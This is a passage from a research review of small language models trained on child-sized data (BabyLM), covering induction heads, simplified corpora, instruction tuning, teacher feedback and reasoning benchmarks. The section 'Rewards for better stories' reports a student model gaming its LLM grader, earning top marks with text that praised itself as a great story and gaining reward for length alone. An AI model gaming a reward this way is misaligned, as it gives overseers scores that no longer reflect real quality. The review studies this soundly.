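2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the new "Mrs" with that added information. It gives most of its attention to "Okafor", because "Okafor" also followed "Mrs", and it raises the probability of that word.

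Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, call induction heads particularly important for learning new associations from the input alone. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) provides direct evidence. The researchers gave models artificial sequences to learn from the prompt, then switched off the induction heads. The accuracy of models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse than before. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

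Induction heads are the mechanism that Charpentier and colleagues had in mind when they gave up on prompting BabyLM models and cited an estimate of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Newer experiments have produced them with far less text. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained GPT-2 models on web text with many different settings, and added Pythia models of up to 7 billion parameters. They found that the number of tokens needed, *N*, depends on the batch size *B*, which is how many passages the model processes before each adjustment of its parameters, and on the passage length *C* in tokens:

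*N* ≈ 574,000 × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38

Model size made no significant difference. If each adjustment uses a batch of 16 passages of 128 tokens, the formula gives about 21 million tokens. With the Pythia models' batches of 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, it gives about 820 million. Small batches require more adjustments but much less text, so an estimate in the billions partly reflects the large batches laboratories use to train large models.

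BabyLM's GPT-2 baseline used batches of 16 passages of 512 tokens. By the same formula, it should have formed induction heads after about 35 million tokens, well within its first pass through the 100-million-word corpus. The real figure may be higher, because the organisers adjusted the model's weights much less at each step than Aoyama and colleagues did. Still, a lack of induction heads is probably not the main reason prompting failed.

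The text also has to contain enough repetition. In Aoyama and colleagues' experiments, no induction heads formed when only 30 percent of passages contained a repeated word pair, or when passages were 16 tokens or shorter. The second result may matter for BabyLM, where several teams cut their text into single sentences. Aoyama and colleagues also generated artificial text in which they separately varied how often an earlier word came up again and how often the same word then followed it. For induction heads to form, the same word had to follow about a third of the time when 10 percent of tokens repeated an earlier one, and about nine times in ten when only 1 percent did. Speech to children may well meet these conditions, since adults repeat themselves so much.

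However, a model can have induction heads and still be unable to learn a task from a few examples. Aoyama and colleagues cite other 2025 work that attributes this ability to a different set of heads. Muckatira and colleagues' results also suggest that induction heads are not enough. By the formula, their 165-million-parameter model should have formed induction heads after about 400 million of its 22 billion training tokens, yet examples in the prompt lowered its scores. They suspect that the model was too small. If they are right, most BabyLM models would still be unable to learn from examples in the prompt, even if trained on far more text.

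### TinyHelen and the LEANER datasets

Yang, Kindratenko and Zhai (2025), in *TinyHelen's First Curriculum*, kept much closer to a child's budget. They named their model after Helen Keller and called its training data LEANER. They started with about 100 million tokens, of which 65 percent came from web pages, 15 percent from code, and 5 percent each from books, textbooks and mathematics. The rest came from conversations and Simple English Wikipedia. GPT-4 then rewrote most of it under these rules:

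- use simple grammar and only the 2,000 most common words;
- remove advertisements, links and formatting;
- replace each person's name with one from a short list that has the same initial;
- shorten the names of places and organisations to two letters and a common noun, so that Australia becomes "AU country";
- replace exact dates with vague ones unless the meaning depends on them;
- describe manufactured things in everyday words.

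GPT-4 rewrote only the comments and explanations in the code. It left the mathematics unchanged, and Yang, Kindratenko and Zhai chose the easiest problems first. The resulting dataset had 71 million tokens.

These rules remove facts as well as difficult words. A lesson on entrepreneurship and business management became one on starting and running a shop. An article about Barry Gibb re-recording the Bee Gees' songs became one about "Mr. Benjamin and friends". A definition of histiocytosis, an illness in which the body has too many of a certain kind of cell, became one of "HI Illness", in which a person has too many "HI cells". A model can learn from that sentence how people define an illness, but not what histiocytosis is.

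Yang, Kindratenko and Zhai trained four kinds of small model, each with about 14 million parameters, on the ordinary-language part of either the original or the simplified text. They then fine-tuned and tested them on a simplified version of GLUE. All four did better on average after training on the simplified text, although there was less of it. For example, a Llama-style model scored 75.3 percent instead of 72.3 at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 88.7 instead of 83.1 at judging whether a review is positive. GPT-4 had simplified the test items under similar rules, so this comparison favours the simplified training text, just as the vocabulary filter favoured Muckatira and colleagues' models.

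Following instructions proved much harder. Yang, Kindratenko and Zhai had GPT-4 simplify a public collection of requests paired with responses, which reduced it from about 10 million tokens to 7 million. Fine-tuning on such pairs is called instruction tuning. They trained the 14-million-parameter Llama-type model on each combination of original and simplified text, then asked the four resulting models 1,594 simple questions written by GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4 marked each answer out of five for grammar, coherence and specificity, which includes relevance and accuracy.

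| Pretraining text | Instruction text | Grammar | Coherence | Specificity | Total out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Simplified | Original | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| Original | Simplified | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Simplified | Simplified | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 3.5 |

With the original instruction text, simplified pretraining raised the total by 1.4 points, or about half. But the best model still scored only 4.1 out of 15, which Yang, Kindratenko and Zhai describe as bad. Part of that score came from stock phrases. When the best model had no answer, it tended to reply that as an AI it could not do what the question asked, and GPT-4 apparently gave these fluent refusals more marks than the incoherent strings of words the other models sometimes produced. The best model's total was 4.2 on questions that closely resembled its instruction text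 and 3.4 on those that resembled it least.

Yang, Kindratenko and Zhai conclude that 71 million tokens are too few for a model of this size to learn to follow instructions, and that a larger model would overfit, memorising the text instead of learning from it. The variety of the text must also matter. Eldan and Li's 2.5-million-parameter model followed instructions about children's stories much better, though on a different test and after training on several times as much text. The TinyHelen model was trained on much less text, which covered shops, illnesses, songs, computer code and arithmetic, so each kind of sentence appeared far less often.

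### The same content in plainer words

Both projects changed what the text was about. To isolate the effect of the wording, Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, took 2 billion tokens of educational web pages and had Llama 3.1 8B simplify them one paragraph at a time. In one of their examples, a sunset that "cast its warm orange glow over Manila Bay" becomes one that "gave Manila Bay a warm, orange light", which keeps the place name. When a rewrite was much longer or shorter than the original, they dropped that paragraph from both versions.

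They then trained models with 28 million to 500 million parameters on each version. These are the results at 256 million:

| Test | Original wording | Simplified wording |
|---|---|---|
| Average of seven GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks, after fine-tuning | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| BLiMP (grammar) | 72.4 | 72.5 |
| BLiMP supplement (dialogue and questions) | 62.6 | 63.7 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 61.0 | 61.1 |
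| EWoK (everyday knowledge) | 56.2 | 55.1 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 42.1 | 38.8 |
| Entity Tracking (objects in boxes) | 29.7 | 22.6 |

Simplifying the training text made almost no difference after fine-tuning, at any model size. It raised scores on the BLiMP supplement at every size, by 0.7 to 3.1 points. Models trained on the original text usually did better on everyday knowledge, and did better at tracking objects at all the middle sizes. Simple text mainly helped the smallest models, whose ability to predict the next word fell off much less when they trained on it.

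The effect on PIQA was small, whereas Muckatira and colleagues' filter had raised that score by 5 to 9 points in their largest pair of models, so much of their gain probably came from the books and everyday subjects that the filter let through. Changes in content may also explain much of TinyHelen's gain, because GPT-4 also removed advertisements, scrambled text and thousands of names. These changes make text easier for a small model by giving it less to learn, so the model also knows less afterwards.

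Simplifying text also doesn't shorten it much. Velasco and Roque's simplified corpus had 1.44 billion words, against 1.57 billion in the original, so stating the same facts took only 8 percent fewer words. For a model to learn a wide range of facts, its training text must contain them, and simple wording doesn't fit many more of them into 100 million words.

A plain version may be more useful alongside the original than in place of it. *Beyond Repetition* (Roque and Velasco, 2025) used the same pair of corpora and compared training twice on the original with training once on a mix of both versions. After fine-tuning, the mix raised a 256-million-parameter model's average score from 73.9 to 75.7, but a 124-million-parameter model gained only 0.2 points. Both models' Entity Tracking scores rose by about 5 points. Training on the plain version first and then the original helped the smaller model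 slightly more than mixing them did, but helped the larger model less.

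## Teaching BabyLM models to follow instructions and converse

After pretraining alone, a language model continues whatever text it receives, which often isn't what the user wants. Given the question "What is the capital of Peru?", it may add another quiz question, because lists of questions are common on the web. Instruction tuning addresses this by training the model further on requests paired with good responses. The training works much like next-word pretraining, except that usually only errors in the response count. For a request *x* and a response made up of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training reduces the sum

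−Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

The model therefore learns to write responses to requests, and not to write the requests themselves.

Developers of large models usually think instruction tuning draws out abilities that the model already formed in pretraining. The tuning examples are too few to teach geography or arithmetic from scratch, yet a tuned model can answer questions on subjects that none of them mention. On this view, a large model could already complete "The capital of Peru is" with "Lima", and tuning makes it more likely to give that answer when asked. If so, instruction tuning can do little for a model that didn't learn enough in pretraining.

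The main problem for BabyLM models in conversation may be that they know too little to answer, or that they have too weak a grasp of what makes a reply relevant. A shortage of conversation in the training data is unlikely to be the main problem, because more than half of the 2025 corpus is transcribed or scripted speech. Small models can follow instructions within a narrow subject, as TinyStories-Instruct showed, but they may struggle with general questions, as TinyHelen did.

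### Conversation before any tuning

Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, asked two BabyLM models what they liked to do in summer. BabyLlama, a 2023 entry, repeated the question, then wrote about the length of the months, including the sentence "The months are hotter and colder." Salhan and colleagues' own 125-million-parameter model, trained on 100 million words, replied "What's the matter?" and continued with what could be an argument from a film, including "Look, I'm getting so angry." Most of this is grammatical, but neither model answered the question.

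In *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?*, Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues (2025) measured the problem with a test designed for children. In the original 1996 version, a child heard one puppet ask a question and two others answer it, and had to point out the puppet that gave the silly answer. If the question was "How do you prefer your tea?", one puppet might say "With milk" and the other "In a cup". Askari and colleagues used GPT-4 to expand the original 25 items to 2,250, and checked the new ones by hand. A model passed an item if it gave the sensible answer a higher average probability per token than the silly one, so guessing would score 50 percent.

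Of four model designs trained on 100 million words, GPT-2 did best. The comparison model was OLMo-1B, which has about a billion parameters and was trained on 3 trillion tokens.

| A good answer should | Average of four 100-million-word models | GPT-2, 100 million words | OLMo-1B | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say enough | 58% | 60% | 76% | 58% |
| Leave out the obvious | 59% | 68% | 83% | 78% |
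| Be true | 74% | 76% | 83% | 100% |
| Be relevant | 70% | 72% | 84% | 100% |
| Be polite | 64% | 76% | 67% | 93% |
| Overall | 65% | 70% | 79% | 86% |

The gap in relevance matters most for conversation. The children always noticed when an answer was off the subject, but the small models preferred the relevant answer only about 70 percent of the time. Models with the same four designs did worse with less text, averaging 61 percent on relevance after training on 10 million words.

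However, the comparison with children is rough. Only eight children, with an average age of six to seven, took the original test, and it had five items for each rule. Their 58 percent score on the rule about saying enough represents about 23 correct answers out of 40, which could easily be luck. The children also had to find the odd answer, while the models received no instructions. A model may prefer "In a cup" simply because it is a common phrase, as Askari and colleagues acknowledge. The politeness scores are particularly hard to interpret, because OLMo-1B did worse than a GPT-2 trained on 10 million words, which scored 80 percent. That result may reflect how polite the training text was more than what either model learned about manners.

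### CLASS-IT

Capone, Bondielli and Lenci (2025), in *CLASS-IT*, tried ordinary instruction tuning on models of this kind. They built two Llama-style models, one with 140 million parameters in 12 layers and one with 100 million in 20 narrower layers. They pretrained both on about 91 million words of the BabyLM corpus, going through it eight times, and then used two sets of instruction data:

- **Conversation.** They took telephone calls from Switchboard and paired each turn with the reply to it. Each reply then became the prompt for the next turn. This gave 38,802 pairs containing 1.3 million words.
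- **Questions and answers.** Llama 3.2 3B wrote three questions about each article in a sample from Simple English Wikipedia, with answers of at least two or three sentences in language suitable for a young person. This gave 97,697 items and added 8.7 million words, which kept the total just under 100 million.

The models went through the instruction data ten times, so that data made up about 180 million of the 908 million words they processed. Capone and colleagues compared the untuned models with versions tuned on conversation alone, on questions alone, on both shuffled together, and on one and then the other, in both orders.

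They first fine-tuned every version on GLUE's language-understanding tasks. On each task, at least one instruction-tuned version beat the model without instruction tuning, but no version did so consistently. This is weak evidence for instruction tuning, because even if it made no difference, at least one of the five instruction-tuned versions would beat the other model on about five tasks in six.

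To compare the versions across tasks, Capone and colleagues measured how many standard deviations each score was above or below the average for that task. The 140-million-parameter model tuned on the shuffled data had the highest median. The two versions tuned on one dataset after the other came close, and were the only ones to beat the average on every task. Tuning on conversation alone gave the worst results, but the comparison is unfair because there was much less conversation data. The larger model's advantage over the smaller one was clearer than any benefit from tuning.

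Tuning did not consistently improve scores on the zero-shot tests of grammar, everyday knowledge and object tracking, even though the tuned models had processed more text. Capone and colleagues suggest that tuning made the models better at a narrow kind of exchange but weakened their general grasp of language. They point out that larger models do not seem to have this problem.

None of these tests required a model to respond to an instruction. The zero-shot tests compared the probabilities the model assigned to given texts, and GLUE required it to choose labels. Capone and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test conversation or free writing. CLASS-IT therefore provides evidence about the side effects of instruction tuning, but not about whether the tuned models could answer a simple question.

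### Corrections from a teacher

Instruction tuning uses examples prepared in advance, but a student model can also learn from a teacher model that responds to what it writes. BabyLM had a separate track for this in 2025. Charpentier and colleagues describe the rules. The teacher could be one of three Llama models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, or any language model with fewer than a billion. The teacher could correct or score the student's text, or write new text for it, but the student could not be given the teacher's prediction probabilities. The student could receive at most 100 million words of outside text, including the teacher's, and write at most 100 million words of its own.

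The organisers' baseline learned from corrections. They started with an untrained GPT-2 Small and divided its training into 20 rounds, each with a new part of the BabyLM corpus:

1. The student received the first 256 tokens of each passage and wrote a continuation.
2. Llama 3.1 8B revised the continuation to make it more grammatical, coherent and relevant to the opening.
3. The student trained on the corrected passages seven times, by ordinary next-word prediction.
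4. It then trained twice on pairs made up of its own continuation and the corrected one. A method called SimPO adjusted its parameters to make the corrected version more probable relative to the original.

The last step pairs an example of good writing with the student's own worse attempt, which gives the student information that ordinary text doesn't. The corrected model still scored lower than the GPT-2 baseline trained on plain text on BLiMP, the grammar test (72.2 percent against 74.9), and on Entity Tracking, the test of following objects between boxes (28.1 percent against 31.5). It did better on the measures of human-likeness, mainly because its past tenses for invented verbs were closer to the ones people chose. Corrected film dialogue and storybooks apparently did not make the model better at language in general.

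### Rewards for better stories

The storytelling model by Mayer Martins and colleagues, entered as BLM, won the track. In their method, Llama only scored the student's stories and did not correct them. If *s* is the total of its three marks, out of 9, and *L* is the length of the story, the reward was

*R* = (*s*/9 + 0.4 × *L*/100) / 1.4

with an adjustment that discouraged the student from moving too far from its pretrained state. A training method called proximal policy optimisation then made the choices behind well-rewarded stories more probable, in small steps. Under this formula, a story with no marks at all could still earn up to 0.29 out of 1 for its length.

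The stories that Mayer Martins and colleagues print are much worse than the rise in Llama's scores suggests. The model with the most pretraining earned its highest reward for a passage about a story that was "something inexpressibly a story that made a great deal of sense". Llama gave the passage full marks for coherence and creativity. Mayer Martins and colleagues note that by describing "a great story" the passage appealed directly to the grader, whose instructions included "Be nice!" The passage came from the first 3 percent of the feedback stage. A randomly chosen story from the final third contains the sentence "I consider him much creamered after his teeth." That story earned a reward of 0.27, more than two-thirds of it for length.

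Feedback also contributed little to BLM's victory. It raised the model's competition average by only about a third of a point, mostly through better object tracking, based on the scores Mayer Martins and colleagues give for the model before and after this stage. Before feedback, the model already scored higher overall than the GPT-2 baseline, perhaps because they had pretrained it with a learning rate ten times as high. The feedback stage took 20 hours on a graphics processor, while pretraining on 900 million words took less than 10.

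### ContingentChat

Neither corrections nor story scores teach a model to take part in a conversation, where it has to respond to what the other speaker has just said. Researchers who study children call such an exchange contingent when the replies are prompt and meaningful. Salhan and colleagues tried to train this skill directly in ContingentChat. They gave their 125-million-parameter model two turns from a Switchboard call and had it write the next one. They then had Llama 3.1 8B write a better reply, with instructions to be concise and coherent and to avoid copying. After removing repetitive replies, they trained the smaller model to prefer Llama's version to its own. They repeated this with five separate parts of the data, each time starting from the previous round's model.

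They compared two ways of learning from these pairs. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) keeps the student close to the teacher's reply, while odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) leaves it freer to find other wording. CPO worked slightly better, scoring 0.496 on a combined measure of word variety, vocabulary level and links between sentences, compared with 0.459 for ORPO and 0.425 for a baseline, on a scale from 0 to 1.

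However, the improvement was not consistent. In four-turn conversations limited to 150 tokens per turn, the CPO model scored 0.560, and what appears to be the same model without this training scored 0.497. When the limit was 250 tokens, the CPO model scored lower, with 0.482 against 0.520. Salhan and colleagues also warn that they borrowed these measures from research on written text. A reply can use varied words and consistent tenses without answering the question.

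People therefore judged ten eight-turn dialogues between the trained students and a Llama model. They judged the two students pretrained on 1,024-token passages grammatical and cohesive, but not concise, appropriate or coherent, and found their word choice poor. The two students pretrained on 4,096-token passages failed on all six criteria. In dialogues with three of the four students, Llama got the same marks as the student, which suggests that either the judges were very strict or one bad speaker lowered the marks for both. Even so, this negative result is the most direct evidence on whether a BabyLM model can converse.

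In a second experiment, Salhan and colleagues matched the teacher's language to a learner's level. BlenderBot, a chatbot with 3 billion parameters, produced five candidate replies for each turn. A separate model estimated each reply's difficulty on the scale used by language schools, from A2 (near-beginner) to C2 (near-native), and the system took this estimate into account when choosing a reply. Raising the level step by step brought little benefit. The final grammar scores were 75.2 percent when the difficulty rose and 75.3 percent when it fell. Curriculum learning in pretraining has had similar results.

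The pretraining text may also matter. In early trials, Salhan and colleagues added about 50 million words of informative writing for children, much of it news, to the BabyLM corpus. Models trained on this mixture could not hold a multi-turn conversation. Salhan and colleagues suggest using text closer to what chatbot developers train on.

### Pretraining on dialogue

If relevant replies are hard to teach after pretraining, an alternative is to put more conversation into the pretraining text. Two papers in *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea. In one, Whitney Poh, Michael Tombolini and Libby Barak added artificial questions, like those adults ask children, to training text that wasn't speech to children. The models handled questions better but did worse overall, because the new text had less varied sentence structure.

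Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, trained a model only on exchanges between children and caregivers from CHILDES. It did worse than other models on most of the standard tests, but was very good at telling the right continuation of a dialogue from a wrong one. Further training on pairs of better and worse replies improved its score on this dialogue test, while further training that rewarded the model's own replies had mixed or harmful effects.

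This result is more encouraging than the untuned BabyLM models' result on relevance, and it suggests that a small model can learn which reply belongs in the kind of conversation it trained on. But the model was choosing between finished replies. Writing a relevant reply to a stranger's question is much harder, as the answers about summer showed.

### How the tuned models scored against plain text

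Charpentier and colleagues report the competition's two overall scores for the 2025 models. All the models below were trained within the 100-million-word limit. BLaLM, entered by Patrick Haller, Jonas Golde and Alan Akbik, replaces ordinary attention with a method that needs less computation. It and both GPT baselines learned from plain text.

| Model | Added training | Language tests | Human-likeness | Average |
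|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 baseline | None | 55.4 | 17.1 | 36.2 |
| CLASS-IT | Instruction tuning | 52.9 | 20.4 | 36.6 |
| Teacher-correction baseline | Corrections from Llama | 54.1 | 20.4 | 37.3 |
| BLM | Story scores from Llama | 54.4 | 20.8 | 37.6 |
| BLaLM | None | 54.4 | 23.6 | 39.0 |
| GPT-BERT baseline, equal shares | None | 62.7 | 24.2 | 43.5 |

All three models with added training scored lower than plain GPT-2 on the language tests, and their overall averages were higher only because of their human-likeness scores. GPT-BERT scored well above them on both measures, so a better pretraining design improved results much more than any of these forms of teaching. However, none of the tests in this table measures how well a model answers a question or tells a story.

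Gul and colleagues explain that the organisers dropped the separate track for teacher feedback in 2026 because it had attracted too few entries and none had outperformed the models in the Strict track. The words a student model generates now count towards the limit on its total exposure. Toxic replies in dialogue with a teacher were one reason for the detoxified corpus.

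## Reasoning and everyday knowledge from ten million words

If BabyLM models converse badly because they know too little, they should also do badly on tests of everyday knowledge and simple inference. Two studies from late 2026 let us check this for models trained on 10 million words. One describes the model that led the public leaderboard in September. The other compares models trained on BabyLM's mixture of conversation and simple text with models trained on an encyclopaedia.

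### The leading model of September 2026

An autonomous AI research system called Qiushi Engine built the leading model. Yang and colleagues, who developed the system at Zhejiang University, set its goals and gave it two graphics processors. Its agents then searched the literature, designed the methods, ran the experiments and chose what to investigate next. The work had three stages:

1. Build a strong model. Qiushi Engine paired passages with restatements of the same content, then shortened the restatements and used the words this saved for more pairs.
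2. Find out why some ways of arranging text taught a model more than others.
3. Train the first model further, using what the experiments had shown.

The first stage produced a gap-filling model with about 36 million parameters, which scored 42.02 overall. Qwen3.5-9B, a much larger language model trained on vastly more text, wrote the restatements. The pairs fill about a fifth of the 10-million-word corpus, so Qwen wrote a noticeable part of it, although it only rephrased existing passages.

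The second-stage experiments started from the distinction between being trained on information and learning to use it. In the earlier example, someone moves a key from a drawer to a box. A model trained on the sentence describing the move has learned to use that information only if the sentence changes its prediction of where the key is now.

To measure the difference, Qiushi Engine had models fill in missing words in a restatement, with either the original passage or a neutral text in front of it. It counted only tokens absent from the original passage, so copying could not help. It then compared models trained on extra pairs with a reference model that wasn't. For a model trained on passages paired with restatements, the original passage multiplied the probability of the right token by 2.2 times as much as it did for the reference model. For a model trained on passages paired with exact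 copies, it helped less than half as much, probably because the model had learned to look for a word to copy.

Both effects nearly disappeared when Qiushi Engine put the two halves of each pair into separate training passages. The words were the same, but the two halves never appeared together, so the model could not learn to predict one from the other. However, the benefit was much smaller on ordinary pairs of articles from Wikipedia and Simple English Wikipedia. The models had mostly improved at the kind of restatement they were trained on.

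Another experiment tested whether models could apply a learned skill to new symbols. The models had to pick out one of four objects and give its attribute, a task similar to reading "A is red, B is blue, C is green, D is yellow" and giving the colour of B. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. At first the models were right every time with symbols familiar from training and 87.5 percent of the time with new ones. After further training to predict whole sequences, accuracy fell to 87.2 percent with familiar symbols and 40.2 percent with new ones, so a test that used only familiar symbols would have missed most of the loss. Alternating this training with practice on the answers kept accuracy at 100 percent with familiar symbols and 83.3 percent with new ones.

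In the third stage, Qiushi Engine left the original passages visible but hid many more words in the restatements, so that nearby words gave fewer clues. It trained the model on only some of the hidden words and added a penalty for changing the model's predictions on ordinarily masked text. The resulting model scored 42.25, and a second run 42.23. Continuing the first model's ordinary training instead gave 42.09 and 42.12, so the new method added only about 0.12 to 0.15 points.

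### What a score of 42.25 means

The overall score is the average of nine results. If *N* is the average of the seven language tests and *H* is the average of two measures of similarity to people, then

overall score = (7*N* + 2*H*) / 9

The leading model had an *N* of 53.15 and an *H* of 4.10, which gives 42.25. The human-likeness figure looks very low partly because of its scale. One of its two parts measures how much of the variation in people's reading times the model's predictions explain, after allowing for things like word length, and even a small percentage can be meaningful. The other part compares the order in which the model and children learn words. It counts as zero unless the correlation passes a statistical test, and nine of the ten strong entries that Yang and colleagues list scored zero on this part. The tenth scored −15.10, which put it eighth of the ten overall even though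 it had the best average on the language tests.

Scores on the language tests should also be compared with what guessing would score. One of these tests, COMPS, measures whether a model can apply properties to the right concepts, including new ones. For example, a model should give "a dax has a beak" a higher probability after "a dax is a duck" than after "a dax is a cow". Another, GlobalPIQA, tests judgments about everyday physical actions and the uses of objects. Its English part has 103 questions with four options and 100 with two, and each set counts for half the score, so guessing would average 37.5 percent.

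| Test | Guessing | Leading model | Range across the ten entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (grammar) | 50 | 68.27 | 67.13–73.11 |
| BLiMP supplement (dialogue and questions) | 50 | 63.28 | 56.01–66.52 |
| GLUE and SuperGLUE, after fine-tuning | About 48 | 69.05 | 65.29–70.44 |
| EWoK (everyday knowledge) | 50 | 49.82 | 49.82–56.07 |
| COMPS (properties of concepts) | 50 | 52.16 | 52.05–55.43 |
| GlobalPIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 37.5 | 40.05 | 36.08–40.68 |
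| Entity Tracking (objects in boxes) | 20 | 29.40 | 16.59–29.40 |

Random guessing would average about 44 across the seven tests, and the leading model averages 53. About four-fifths of that difference comes from the two grammar tests and from GLUE, where the model first trains on thousands of labelled examples. On EWoK, the best model in the competition did no better than chance.

None of the ten entries clearly beat guessing on GlobalPIQA either. With only 203 questions, guessing would typically score within about 3 points of 37.5, and every entry falls roughly within that range. The test still had a large effect on the ranking. Qiushi Engine's second model scored about 1.5 points higher on GlobalPIQA than its first, a net gain of three correct answers. Those three answers account for about three-quarters of the rise in overall score from 42.02 to 42.25.

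The improvement in Entity Tracking is more convincing. In both runs, the model scored about 29.4 percent with the new method, compared with about 28.1 percent with ordinary further training. The moved-key example involves this same ability, so the gain appeared where predicted. But the model still chose the wrong answer in about seven cases out of ten.

Better grammar did not come with better everyday knowledge or entity tracking. RecGPT-10M had the highest BLiMP score of the ten, at 73.11, and the lowest Entity Tracking score, at 16.59. The entry with the best EWoK score, 56.07 percent, was second to last on BLiMP. That EWoK score shows that a model can learn a little everyday knowledge from 10 million words, although most entries learned almost none.

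### Learning from the Encyclopaedia Britannica

*Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, by Edoardo Vaira, Georgios Chavales and Pierre Nugues of Lund University, compares BabyLM text with the 1911 Britannica. The comparison helps show how far weak Entity Tracking scores depend on the kind of text. Britannica articles average over 1,000 words, while BabyLM text is mostly separate utterances and lines of dialogue averaging under nine words.

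For each corpus, they took samples of 10 million and 37 million words. They trained two or three large models on each sample, with 360 million to 705 million parameters, and then distilled two of them into a 58-million-parameter student. They also trained a student without distillation. They did everything twice, with different random starting values. These are the average differences between the distilled students, in percentage points:

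| Test | 10 million words | 37 million words |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | BabyLM ahead by 7.6 | BabyLM ahead by 10.6 |
| BLiMP supplement | BabyLM ahead by 10.8 | BabyLM ahead by 7.1 |
| Entity Tracking | Britannica ahead by 19.6 | Britannica ahead by 4.9 |

BabyLM text gave the higher BLiMP grammar score in all 20 comparisons, across every design, both amounts of text and both runs. Because BabyLM's text breaks into more tokens, Vaira and colleagues also repeated one set of runs with the same number of training steps for both corpora, and BabyLM text still gave the higher grammar score.

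The Entity Tracking result is much less stable. Models trained on Britannica led in 18 of the 20 comparisons, but by widely varying margins. A student distilled from a different pair of large models was 22.6 points ahead in one run and 5.5 in the other. A 705-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained on 37 million words of Britannica was 13.7 points ahead of its BabyLM counterpart in one run and 7.4 points behind in the other.

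Vaira and colleagues suggest that long descriptive passages, with a steady topic and frequent third-person reference, resemble the test's short narratives more than snippets of conversation do. That may be part of the explanation. But in the first run, the Britannica student's score fell from 37.1 to 21.8 percent when the text grew from 10 million to 37 million words, which is hard to explain if the model had learned to track objects. The 10-million-word student also did better than both of its large teacher models, which scored around 26 percent. Distillation lowered the BabyLM student's score from 23.1 to 14.8 percent, which is below chance. Several of the test's wrong answers can be reached by shortcuts, so large swings in either direction may come from a change in which shortcut a model uses.

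Training on an encyclopaedia did not improve everyday knowledge. In the first run, the distilled students trained on 10 million words scored 49.8 percent on EWoK with Britannica and 50.1 percent with BabyLM. The 1911 Britannica has an article on quinsy, a complication of tonsillitis, but its editors had little reason to explain obvious facts, such as that an emptied cup has no water in it. On COMPS, the scores were 51.2 and 52.0 percent, rising to 53.4 and 54.7 percent with 37 million words.

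### Reasoning tests from child psychology

Psychologists have many tests of reasoning for children, and most need no specialist knowledge. *BabyReasoningBench* (Dhole, 2026) turns 19 of them into multiple-choice questions for BabyLM models. They include the Sally-Anne test, in which a child must realise that someone will look for an object where she left it, because she did not see anyone move it. Others test analogies, cause and effect, and simple logic, such as working out that A is bigger than C if A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. GPT-5.2 wrote one question for each test and then ten variants of it, and Dhole checked them by hand.

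Dhole gave the questions to BabyLM's two GPT-2 baselines. The one trained on 10 million words answered 52.2 percent correctly and the one trained on 100 million answered 53.6 percent, a difference of three questions out of 209. Dhole does not state how many options each question had, but if most had two, both models scored close to chance.

The results on individual tests swing wildly:

| Test | 10 million words | 100 million words |
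|---|---|---|
| Physical cause and effect | 7 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Simple "what if" questions | 2 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| Ordering (A, B and C) | 1 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Logic with make-believe premises | 7 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Working out a causal structure | 9 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Sally-Anne | 7 of 11 | 7 of 11 |

Dhole reads this as uneven competence, with some real gains in causal and physical reasoning. It seems at least as likely that the scores reflect preferences for certain wordings. The 11 questions in each test are variants of one original, so a model that happens to prefer the wording of the right answer will get most of them right, and one with the opposite preference will get most of them wrong. A model that could reason from make-believe premises would also be unlikely to lose that ability after training on ten times as much text.

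Apart from this benchmark, there is very little evidence on logic in BabyLM models. Nobody appears to have published a test of their arithmetic or planning. High scores on either would be surprising, given the models' low scores on Entity Tracking, which requires only a few simple updates to a list.

### Why facts take more text than grammar

Researchers had found this gap between grammar and knowledge before BabyLM existed. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) compared RoBERTa models trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words with the original RoBERTa-base, trained on about 30 billion. On BLiMP, the models trained on 100 million words scored within 9 points of people, and RoBERTa-base scored only 6 points higher than they did. For agreement, as in "the keys are", nearly all the improvement came between 1 million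 and 10 million words.

Other abilities needed far more text. On most of five SuperGLUE tasks, scores rose fastest after the first billion words and were still rising at 30 billion. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models could use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. In a sentence like "The jug didn't fit in the cupboard because it was too tall", for example, "it" must be the jug. Scores on these questions rose clearly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words. *Probing Across Time* (2021) found the same order during the training of a single model. RoBERTa learned linguistic information quickly, facts and common sense more slowly, and reasoning hardly at all.

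The main reason is probably that grammatical patterns appear far more often than particular facts. At BabyLM's average of about 7.5 words per sentence, 10 million words contain about 1.3 million sentences. Many of them have a verb that agrees with its subject, so the model sees a great many examples of that rule, while a particular fact may appear once or not at all.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, turn this idea into a mathematical theory. In their model of language, a fixed set of grammatical patterns recurs in every sentence, while the stock of facts keeps growing and most facts are rare. Leaving out some slowly changing factors, the extra prediction error that remains after training on *N* sentences is at most about

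*A*/*N*^(1−α) + *B*/*N*

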